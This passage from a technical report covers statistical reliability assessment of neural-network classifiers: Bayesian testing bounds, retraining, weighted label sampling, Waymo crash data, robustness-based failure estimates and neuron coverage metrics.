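Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove what that prior is for a common case. The assessor believes with probability θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is below a larger value p. After n failure-free demands, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least:

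θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The least favourable prior places all of the probability θ at ε and the rest just above p. A failure-free test does the least to separate good systems from bad ones at these two values.

Suppose an assessor of the sign detector is 90% sure before testing that its failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below 2 × 10⁻⁴. After 3,933 failure-free demands, the first term is 0.9 × 0.961 = 0.865 and the second is 0.1 × 0.455 = 0.046. The confidence is the first term divided by the sum of the two, 0.865 / 0.911, or 95%. The assessor needs about a quarter of the 15,000 demands that the zero-failure rule requires.

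Most of this confidence comes from the prior belief. An assessor who is 90% sure has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds. Under the zero-failure rule, 3,933 successes would give just 54% confidence. The number of demands depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Prior belief that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
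|---|---|
| 10% | 27,100 |
| 50% | 15,500 |
| 80% | 8,200 |
| 90% | 3,900 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the assessor already believes the claim and needs no test. If the assessor has stated no belief about values smaller than ε, the method cannot support a bound below ε, however many demands succeed.

A single failure can sharply reduce the assessor's confidence. The belief that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ includes the possibility of an almost perfect system, which would hardly ever fail. In the worst case, the failure is therefore strong evidence of a bad system. To limit this effect, the assessor has to state the lowest credible failure probability. If it is 10⁻⁶, the assessor needs about 30,400 demands in total, including the failed one, and if it is 10⁻⁹, about 64,800. Without a lowest value, further successes can never restore the confidence. A conventional test that allows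 one failure needs 23,700 demands, so the conservative method can be stricter.

The records must also distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who has set a lowest credible value only for all failures together. If the log shows that the one failure was a false alarm, the assessor's confidence drops to zero permanently, because under the worst prior, good monitors may fail only by missing dangers. If the log records only "one failure", the same assessor can regain confidence after enough successes. The vaguer log therefore gives the more favourable result, and they warn that claims based on it can be dangerously optimistic. If the assessor sets a lowest value for each type of failure, confidence can recover with the detailed log too.

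The worst-case prior for one measure, such as confidence in a bound, may not be the worst case for another, such as the expected failure probability. Zhao, Salako and colleagues found that confusing the two leads to optimistic errors. The formula assumes that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown to the model, the probability that one failure immediately follows another.

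### What could justify 90% confidence beforehand

The developer's record with earlier networks could give the assessor some prior confidence in a new one. If n projects that used the same process have all met their target, and the assessor started with no opinion about the process, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next project will also succeed as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But the assessor must know that all eight networks had a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ or less, and by the zero-failure rule that takes about 300,000 failure-free demands for each network. A developer with large fleets in service might have such records. For a first product, justifying the 90% would take far more demands than the 11,000 it saves. The new network must also be similar enough to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure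 this similarity for software.

The system's design is a more promising source of confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple backup that does not use machine learning, such as a function that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a function by conventional methods. The confidence then applies to the whole system, and the assessor cannot transfer it to the network.

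In their safety framework for deep neural networks, Zhao and colleagues propose deriving ε for the network itself from robustness verification, and θ from the assessor's trust in the verification tool and its assumptions. They acknowledge that how to quantify that trust is an open problem. Salako and Muhammad propose a structured procedure in which experts weigh test results, development records and experience with comparable systems. This makes the judgment easier to audit, but they say it does not give an objectively correct prior.

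The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the 90% already reflects a successful test on 4,000 approaches, the assessor cannot count those approaches again among the 3,900 that raise it to 95%. If the network has failed on several of them, a belief in 10⁻⁵ is hard to defend. For a network without an independent backup, 90% confidence in such a small value will rarely be justified, and an assessor who uses it should also show the result for 50%.

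### What retraining does to the evidence

Retraining changes the network, so the old test results no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair to safety-critical software can do unlimited harm, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long run without a failure.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence from an old version an assessor can reuse for a new one. The assessor also states the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old. The figures below come from applying their formula to the sign detector, whose old version has passed 3,933 demands. The assessor still wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.

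| Belief that the new network is no worse | Further failure-free demands |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 1,100 |
| 80% | 10,200 |

The number of demands in the last row exceeds the 3,900 that the old network needed. In the worst case, the remaining 20% of doubt is all about the possibility that the old network was nearly perfect and the new one is just above the limit. The old network's successes cannot reduce that doubt, and a very long record can even increase it. An assessor who has separate grounds for being 90% sure of the new network would do better to start again and test it on 3,900 demands.

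Retraining a network voids its old test results, but replacing them can be faster than for a modified physical system. The labelled recordings are still correct, so testers can run the new network on the same 15,000 approaches in minutes. This works only if the developer has not used those recordings for training or for choosing between versions. A team that retrains after studying the failures in its test set has to collect new test recordings. Recordings are also less useful for a network that steers a vehicle, because a different steering decision changes what the camera records next.

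### Saving labels without biasing the estimate

Unlabelled images are often plentiful, and labels are the main expense. Guerriero describes a technique from *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), in which testers select a small, representative set of operational inputs and people label only those. Other methods deliberately sample more of the inputs on which the network is likely to fail. To keep the estimate unbiased, testers then have to weight each result by how much they over- or under-sampled that kind of input:

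estimated failure probability = (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · 1[failure on xᵢ]

Here P(xᵢ) is the probability of input xᵢ in the operational profile and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test sample. The delivery van from the earlier example takes 90% of its images by day, with a 1% error rate, and 10% at night, with a 10% error rate. Testers might label 500 images of each kind and find 5 daytime errors and 50 night-time errors. Each daytime error has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each night-time error has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is (5 × 1.8 + 50 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 1.9%, the correct pmi. Without the weights, it would be 5.5%.

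Testers can use the network's scores to choose which images to sample. Suppose the network gives 95% of images a high score and errs on 0.1% of these, and gives the other 5% a low score and errs on 20% of those. Its pmi is then 1.1%. A simple random sample of 10,000 labeled images estimates this with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. If testers instead draw 60% of the sample from the high-scoring images and 40% from the low-scoring ones, they need about 2,300 labels for the same precision. TreeFI distributes fault injections using the same rule that produces this split.

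Here too, a misleading score wastes labels but does not bias the estimate, as long as every input that can occur in service has some chance of selection and the tester knows that chance. A program that searches for failures usually meets neither condition, so testers cannot estimate a failure probability from its results.

The saving almost disappears when the aim is to show that failures are very rare. Testers need about 14,200 high-scoring images without an error to show that errors on such images alone contribute less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the pmi, compared with 15,000 images for a simple random sample. Any method that labels fewer must assume that the network is rarely wrong when its score is high, which is part of what the test should establish. Salako and Muhammad mention simulation methods that make rare dangerous scenarios more frequent, but these typically depend on a validated model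 of how often the scenarios really occur.

### Models whose output varies between runs

Some models do not give the same output every time. A language model, for example, usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. On a given input x, such a model has a failure probability r(x) that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and its overall failure probability is:

p = Σ P(x) · r(x)

The zero-failure rule still holds if testers draw a new input for every trial and run the model on it once. They need about 15,000 inputs to show a failure rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, as before. Repeated runs on the same input can't replace new inputs. Suppose a model always fails on one input in 5,000 and never on the rest, so that p is 2 × 10⁻⁴. A test of 15,000 different inputs would miss the problem 5% of the time. A test of 1,000 inputs with 15 runs each also has 15,000 runs, but it would miss the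 problem 82% of the time.

Running a model several times on each input helps show whether its failures are random or tied to particular inputs. Two models may both fail on 1% of runs, one because it fails occasionally on every input and the other because it always fails on 1% of inputs. A majority vote over several runs would nearly eliminate the first model's failures but would not reduce the second's. The extra runs also take little extra work if one label is enough to check all the outputs for an input.

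The settings that control randomness in the network's outputs are part of the tested system, so changing them affects the evidence in the same way as retraining. Testers also have to keep the outputs, because a second run may not reproduce a failure.

### What driverless mileage shows

Driverless cars have produced the largest body of operating evidence for systems that rely on neural networks. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure rule to these cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as good. They estimated that it would take about 5 billion miles to show a rate 20% better than the human one, with some fatalities in the record.

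Zhao, Salako and colleagues repeated the first calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles without a fatality, but one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. This does not complete their test, which requires an unchanged vehicle and no fatalities. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The company publishes rates for more frequent kinds of crash:

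| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. By the method for tests with failures, 3 crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of 0.029 crashes per million miles with 95% confidence, about a seventh of the human rate. The difference is too large to be chance, even if a few crashes are missing because Waymo could not obtain the police report.

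The figures for human drivers are harder to establish. Waymo matches them to the areas where its cars drive and raises the injury rate to account for unreported crashes, but it cannot adjust for the time of day. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles and reported 68% fewer crashes that drivers must report to the police, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The results support the claim that the cars crash less than human drivers, but the size of the advantage depends on the place and on which crashes are counted.

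The 271.3 million miles driven are too few to show that the cars meet the numerical limits for safety equipment. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, that distance takes about 18 million hours. Even with no serious crashes, this would only support an upper bound of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per hour, which is 17 times the 10⁻⁸ per hour that ASIL D allows for hardware failures.

The mileage is even weaker evidence about any single network in the car. If one camera takes 30 images a second, it takes about 2 × 10¹² images in 18 million hours. A network that mislabels one image in 10,000 would have made about 200 million mistakes. There could still have been only 3 serious crashes if other sensors, later images or the planning software made up for nearly all of those mistakes. Other road users affect the crash count too. *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars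 ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into theirs 40% less often. Neither figure can be converted into a probability of misclassification.

The 271.3 million miles also cover years of software changes. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough, and uses the crash record only afterwards, to check that the process works. To estimate the failure probability of one network in one release, an assessor would need a random sample of that network's outputs in service, together with the correct answers.

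## Combining robustness tests with the operational profile

A labelled image normally gives one test result. Its label probably also holds for images that differ from it only slightly, so testers can run the network on thousands of these variants without labelling them. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a reliability assessment model that combines these results with the operational profile to estimate the pmi. Dong and colleagues extended the model to images and tried it on two robots.

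### From an integral to a sum over cells

For inputs that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel, the sum that defines the pmi becomes an integral:

pmi = ∫ 1[f(x) ≠ y(x)] · OP(x) dx

Here OP(x) is the operational profile as a probability density, so the chance of meeting an input from a small region around x is OP(x) times the size of the region. Nobody can calculate this integral directly, because nobody knows the correct label y(x) for every possible input. The model therefore replaces it with a sum over small regions, or cells:

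pmi = Σ OPᵢ · λᵢ

OPᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network mislabels an input from that cell. The earlier calculation for the delivery van has the same form with two cells, day and night: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

The assessor works through four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
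2. Estimate OPᵢ for each cell from recorded inputs.
3. Estimate λᵢ by running the network on random inputs from the cell and counting the wrong labels.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell, add the products and work out the uncertainty of the total.

### Robustness to the true label

Robustness tests usually check whether the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. That is not enough for step 3, because the earlier program that always answers "bird" would be perfectly robust. *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Ruan and Huang, 2020) discusses a less obvious case, the invariant example, in which an image is changed so that a human sees a different class but the network keeps the old label. The network would pass a test that only compares its new output with its earlier one.

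The model therefore compares every output with the true label. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call robustness to the true label "astuteness" and require the network to be right on every input in the region. Dong and colleagues instead measure the share of inputs the network gets right. If a network mislabels 3 of 10,000 random variants of an image, it fails the strict test, but its λ is only 0.0003.

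This share is a measure of probabilistic robustness, which *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts with worst-case robustness. The worst case matters if an attacker may search for the three bad variants. The share is more useful for accidental failures, provided the random variants resemble the disturbances in service. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues argue in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) that a network in a road vehicle will almost certainly not be perfectly robust, so its manufacturer needs to know how far it falls short.

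### How far apart the classes lie

Testers can give an altered image the label of the original only if the change has not moved it into another class. Yang and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. In such a distribution, regions of radius less than r around inputs from different classes cannot overlap, so testers can give every point in a region the label of its centre.

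They measured these distances in four image collections. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Smallest distance between classes | Usual disturbance in robustness tests |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 |
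| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The results exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. *OCCAM* (2024) found that classes are also well separated in Tiny ImageNet, another photo dataset.

Yang and colleagues warn that they measured datasets of images, not the distributions behind them, and that standard datasets are unusually clean. Nobody removes the ambiguous images from an aircraft camera's feed. As the aircraft approaches a distant No Entry sign, the sign grows from a faint speck into a clear shape, and at some point the correct label changes between two nearly identical images, so there is no minimum distance between the classes. Developers can restore a minimum distance by excluding signs below a certain size from the requirement, but the camera will still produce those images.

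Separation between classes is also not enough to determine the label of a new image. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can lie closer to an image from another class than to any from its own, even when the classes are well separated. This matters for cells that contain no labelled data.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Siemens set a deliberately simple problem for student teams in 2021. Each input is a point in the unit square, labelled red or green. Teams had to train a classifier and give a trustworthy upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next point. Siemens suggested that 10⁻³ or lower could be sufficient for safety-related uses, while safety-critical uses would need much lower values.

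Zhao, Huang and colleagues demonstrated their model on this problem. According to their code page, *ReAsDL*, the classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and not a neural network. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so the steps are the same for both.

The smallest distance between a red and a green point in the data was 0.004013, so the cells were made 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. No cell can then contain two known points of different colours, although a new point could still fall in a cell with a point of the other colour. Siemens specified that the classes do not overlap, but they may touch, in which case the smallest observed distance keeps shrinking as the sample grows. Two further artificial data sets, one sparse and one dense, had smallest distances of 0.004392 and 0.002001 respectively.

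To estimate the operational profile, they used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each of the n data points and averages the bumps:

OP(x) ≈ (1/n) · Σ K(x − xⱼ)

K is the shape of the bump, here a bell curve with a width of 0.2. The probability of a cell is approximately the density at its centre times its area, 0.000016. The assessor estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data. Bumps near the edge extend beyond the square, so it is worth checking that the cell probabilities add up to 1. With evenly spread points and a width of 0.2, about 29% of the probability would fall outside.

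In the third step, if a cell's labelled points all have one colour, that colour is the cell's true label. If later data put both colours in one cell, the assessor cautiously sets its error probability to 1. If a cell is empty, the classifier under test labels random points in it and the majority label becomes the "true" one, so the classifier itself determines what counts as correct in that cell.

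The classifier mislabelled 0.05% of its training points and 1.80% of held-out points. The model estimated the pmi at 0.004891 (0.49%), with a 97.5% confidence upper bound of 0.004899. The estimate is nearly five times the 10⁻³ that Siemens suggested. Another team, whose code page is titled *Siemens Mobility's AI Dependability Assessment Challenge*, trained neural networks on the competition's three data sets and reported much more conservative bounds of 15.23%, 8.63% and 5.45%.

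The upper bound does not follow from the numbers as labelled. The formula is

upper bound = estimate + 1.96 · √variance

and the results table lists the variance as 0.000004. Its square root is 0.002, so the bound should be 0.0088, almost twice the published one. The published bound is correct if 0.000004 is already the standard deviation, since 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899. The same reading fits the other two artificial data sets to within rounding, so the column is probably mislabelled.

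On that reading the margin is only 8 millionths, because the calculation treats the errors in 62,500 cells as independent, and independent errors largely cancel out. The margin does not include errors that affect many cells in the same direction, since those would not cancel.

### Why the estimate is below the held-out error

The held-out error is 3.7 times the estimated pmi. Dong and colleagues explain that classifiers for such simple data are very robust. If all cells were equally likely, the average error probability would be 0.002982. Errors are concentrated near the boundary between the colours, in the middle of the square, where data points are also most common. Weighting by the operational profile therefore raises the average to 0.004891. Dong and colleagues regard this figure as a middle point between the unweighted average and the test error.

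This explains why the profile raises the average, but it doesn't explain the gap to the held-out error. If the held-out points follow the operational profile, as the model assumes, their error rate is an unbiased estimate of the pmi, so the two numbers should differ only by chance. With 500 held-out points, an error rate of 1.8% means 9 errors, and a classifier with a pmi of 0.0049 would make at least that many only about once in a thousand tests. A larger test set would make chance an even less likely explanation.

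The labels of the empty cells could account for a gap of this size. Suppose the true boundary is a vertical line at 0.500, the classifier puts it at 0.518, and the points are spread evenly. The classifier then mislabels a strip that is four and a half cells wide and contains 1.8% of all points. In an empty cell wholly inside the strip, every vote is for the wrong colour, so that colour becomes the "true" label and the recorded error is zero. The column of cells that the classifier's boundary cuts in half does show errors, and it contributes 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002. With 10,000 labelled points, about 15% of cells contain at least one and get the correct label, which adds 0.15 × 0.016 = 0.0024. The estimated pmi is therefore 0.0044, about a quarter of the true 0.018.

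The real boundary is not a straight line, and a winding one would have thinner strips that hide fewer errors. But the results for the three data sets are consistent with this explanation:

| Data set | Held-out error | Estimated pmi | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.008290 | 9.7 |
| Main example | 0.0180 | 0.004891 | 3.7 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.005249 | 1.5 |

The held-out error varies by a factor of ten across the data sets, while the estimate varies by a factor of less than two. One would expect this if the method mainly detects errors in cells along the classifier's own boundary and misses larger areas where the classifier is consistently wrong. The data sets differ in other ways too, so this is not proof. Another possible cause is that the labelled cells seem to come from the training data, on which the classifier is almost always right. Repeating the calculation with correct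 labels in the empty cells would show how much each cause contributes. Until then, an assessor should use the held-out error.

### Changes for images

Cells cannot cover the space of possible images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and dividing each pixel's range into only two intervals would create 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, about 10²³⁶. Almost all of them would contain only noise.

Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images first, with a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, one of which reduces an image to a few numbers while the other rebuilds the image from them. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimated the operational profile in this smaller feature space. They then tested regions around rebuilt images. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, just below half the smallest distance between classes. Since they could not test every region, they drew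 k of them at random and calculated a weighted average:

estimated pmi = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the estimated density of the operational profile at that image. This formula is right only if the regions are spread evenly over the feature space. Here they are centred on collected images, and if those images already follow the operational profile, as the model assumes, the weights count the profile twice. For example, if 900 of the delivery van's 1,000 images were taken by day and 100 at night, and the two kinds fill equally large parts of the feature space, each day image gets nine times the weight of a night image. The estimate is then (900 × 9 × 1% + 100 × 1 × 10%) / (900 × 9 + 100 × 1) = 1.1%, whereas an unweighted average would give the correct 1.9%.

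Finding errors inside a region is also harder, because they may be extremely rare. Dong and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which Webb and colleagues adapted for neural networks. The method starts with, for example, 10,000 random variants of an image and scores each by how close the network is to choosing a wrong label. It keeps the tenth with the highest scores, copies them until there are 10,000 again, and changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the level reached. It repeats this until it reaches variants that the network mislabels, then multiplies the shares from all rounds to estimate what share of the region's variants the network mislabels. For one MNIST digit the estimate was 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹, which corresponds to 18 rounds at one tenth and a final share of 58.5%. Simple random sampling would almost certainly never find such an error. Because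 a region may contain no errors, the method stops and reports zero if the estimate falls below a preset minimum.

The probability of 10⁻¹⁹ applies only to uniform noise, in which every pixel changes independently, so it is not enough to show that the network meets a safety target. Rain on the lens or motion blur changes neighbouring pixels together, and uniform noise practically never produces such patterns. It also hardly ever reproduces the original image, because at a radius of 0.3 pixels change by 0.15 on average, which makes nearly all variants visibly noisy.

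### Results for digits, photographs and two robots

Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on images altered to cause errors.

| Network | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
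| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The estimate for the ordinary MNIST network is about a fiftieth of the test error. With equal weights, the average is above the test error, so the weights alone lowered the result by a factor of at least 50. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a very uneven operational profile, but counting the profile twice would exaggerate any unevenness. The rebuilt images may also be easier to classify than the originals, because compression removes unusual details. The MNIST result depends so strongly on the weights that the method is not yet suitable for a numerical safety claim.

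The two measures rank the CIFAR-10 networks differently. Adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but reduced the estimated pmi by two thirds. The ordinary network will make about half as many mistakes if images in service resemble the test images, but the adversarially trained network is the better choice if they contain heavy pixel noise. The radius of 0.1 does not help to decide between them, because it is based on the distance between classes, not on measured noise in service. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) also found that this distance is a poor guide to training, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 was best with less than a fifth of the noise implied by the distance.

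The first robot study used a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment on the seabed. Its network had to detect six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. The researchers compressed each image to 8 numbers and used a radius of 0.06. Adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi, but the network's mean average precision on test images fell from 0.917 to 0.854. Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 for how well a detector finds objects without reporting false ones, averaged over the kinds of object. The pmi estimate covers only classification, so errors in an object's position, late detections and tracking failures need separate measures.

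The second study used a real ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training did much more damage here, reducing mean average precision from 0.988 to 0.814 on the training images and to 0.801 on the test images. On the test images, the score for the one-way sign fell from 0.990 to 0.520, while the score for the cross sign hardly changed. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability if the network loses too much accuracy on ordinary images. *PRBench* (2025), which compares 13 training methods, reports that adversarial training often improves probabilistic robustness as a by-product, but the ground vehicle results show that developers also have to check accuracy for every class on ordinary images.

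They also applied the model to CORONET, a medical tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. CORONET has only 11 inputs, so they could compare the result with an estimate from 100,000 simple random samples, and the two agreed. The comparison supports the simulation method but doesn't test whether the regions or their labels represent real patients. The estimated error probability also rose with the chosen radius.

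### The seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues list their assumptions openly, which makes the model easier to check than most.

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. Classes have a minimum separation, and existing data are enough to estimate it | Objects come into view gradually, and small samples overestimate the gap |
| 2. The data represent the operational profile | Developers often balance training data across classes |
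| 3. All inputs in a small enough cell have the same true label | Any cell that contains a class boundary |
| 4. The network does better than random guessing in every cell | Any area where it is consistently wrong |
| 5. Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Blur, rain and lighting change many pixels together |
| 6. The estimates for the cells are independent | One badly chosen bump width affects every cell |
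| 7. For images, only the random choice of regions adds significant uncertainty | Compression, weights and simulation add their own errors |

The fourth assumption is the hardest to accept. A classifier with a held-out error of 1.8% misclassifies some inputs, and if those errors fill whole cells, the assumption is false in the cells where the assessor needs it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if such failure regions exist, and suggest paying people to label more data there. These regions are hard to find because the classifier's own votes do not reveal them.

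The second assumption is easier to repair. Estimating the profile requires inputs but no labels, so a developer can use recordings from service and update the estimate as conditions change. Repairing the fifth would require a realistic model of disturbances for each camera and environment. Dong and colleagues concede that the sixth is hard to justify. They defend the seventh for cases where the number of tested regions is much smaller than the number available, but for MNIST they tested 70,000 regions, which equals the number of images in the whole dataset, including the 60,000 used to train the network.

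Variants of the same image also cannot replace new images in the zero-failure rule, for the same reason that repeated runs of a language model on one input cannot replace new inputs.

### Later work on the operational profile

Later researchers have applied the sum over cells to language models, using kinds of task instead of regions of pixels. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes one such method, HIP-LLM. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that in the evaluation of HIP-LLM, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user with four tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would see 83.8% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would see 62.3%. The mixes in that evaluation were also illustrative, since nobody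 had measured how people use the model.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) calculates a range for each kind of demand's share of use when usage records are too short to fix the profile precisely. If m of M recorded demands belong to one kind, the usual form of this method puts its share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where the assessor chooses a larger s to be more cautious. With s = 2 and 10 night drives among 100, the share of night driving is between 9.8% and 11.8%, and the delivery van's pmi is between 1.9% and 2.1%. A condition that never appears in the 100 records still gets a share of up to 2%, whereas a simple count would give it zero. The same calculation would work for the sign detector, with weather and light as the conditions. It uses ordinary test results for each kind of demand, so there are no empty cells to label.

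Other researchers estimate accuracy in service directly, by labelling a chosen sample of operational inputs. *DeepSample* (2024) studies methods for choosing the sample, and *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) combines sampling with automatic substitutes for labels. Nobody appears to have compared the estimates from Dong and colleagues' model with a failure rate measured independently in service. The model's robustness results could still help people decide which inputs to label, as the network's own scores can.

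## Indirect measures: test coverage, generalisation bounds and run-time confidence

A developer who cannot collect 15,000 labelled approaches to a No Entry sign may offer a certifier other measures, such as how thoroughly the tests exercised the network or the network's confidence score for each answer. These are easier to obtain than a failure rate, but they help a certifier only if networks with better scores also fail less often.

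### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Software engineers measure how much of a program their tests have run. For the most critical code they use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires at Level A. ISO 26262 highly recommends it for ASIL D, according to Aravantinos and Schlicht in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*. A decision is a point where the program chooses between two branches, and its conditions are the true-or-false statements the choice depends on. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

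Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a program that takes a branch if (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
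| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition and lead to different decisions, so this condition affects the decision. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for the second condition, and tests 1 and 4 for the third. If a programmer had forgotten the check on c, the program would fail test 1.

Cheng and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a single test satisfies MC/DC if the network's neurons use a smooth activation function, such as the arctangent. Each neuron passes the weighted sum of its inputs through a smooth curve, so the program has no branches. A single image therefore runs all the code, and there are no decisions to test.

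Many networks use a different activation function, ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, so every neuron contains a branch. Each of these decisions has only one condition, so MC/DC only requires tests that make every neuron positive once and negative once. Cheng and colleagues consider MC/DC intractable because the number of branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but MC/DC does not require testing every combination. Doing so would be infeasible, since a single layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, combinations.

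As a substitute, *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) show a six-neuron network whose coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. Coverage also depends on the network. The 10,000 MNIST test images of handwritten digits reached 57.7% coverage on one of the *DeepXplore* networks and 83.6% on another.

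Researchers have since proposed many refinements. Multisection coverage divides the range of values that each neuron produced in training into equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Surprise coverage measures whether the test images range from ones that resemble the training data to ones that differ greatly from it. Sign-sign coverage adapts the idea behind MC/DC. It looks for pairs of images between which one neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and a neuron in the next layer switches too.

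A more recent criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this score. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two test images, the variance of its output is 100. Two more images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce the variance to 62.5, although the larger test set is at least as thorough. NLC's inventors suggested ignoring tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot tell when to stop testing.

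### Coverage and the number of faults found

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage helps to find errors. They produced 2,095 test sets by altering images to make eight networks fail, using attack programs modified to increase coverage as well. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the share of successful attacks, only 2 were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

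These were artificial images, so the results might not hold for ordinary ones. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes an experiment with images from standard test sets. The researchers grouped the misclassified images into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. To check this, they retrained a network on 85% of the images in a cluster. It then correctly classified 67% of the remaining images in that cluster, but only 28% of the images in other clusters, so the clusters corresponded to partly separate weaknesses.

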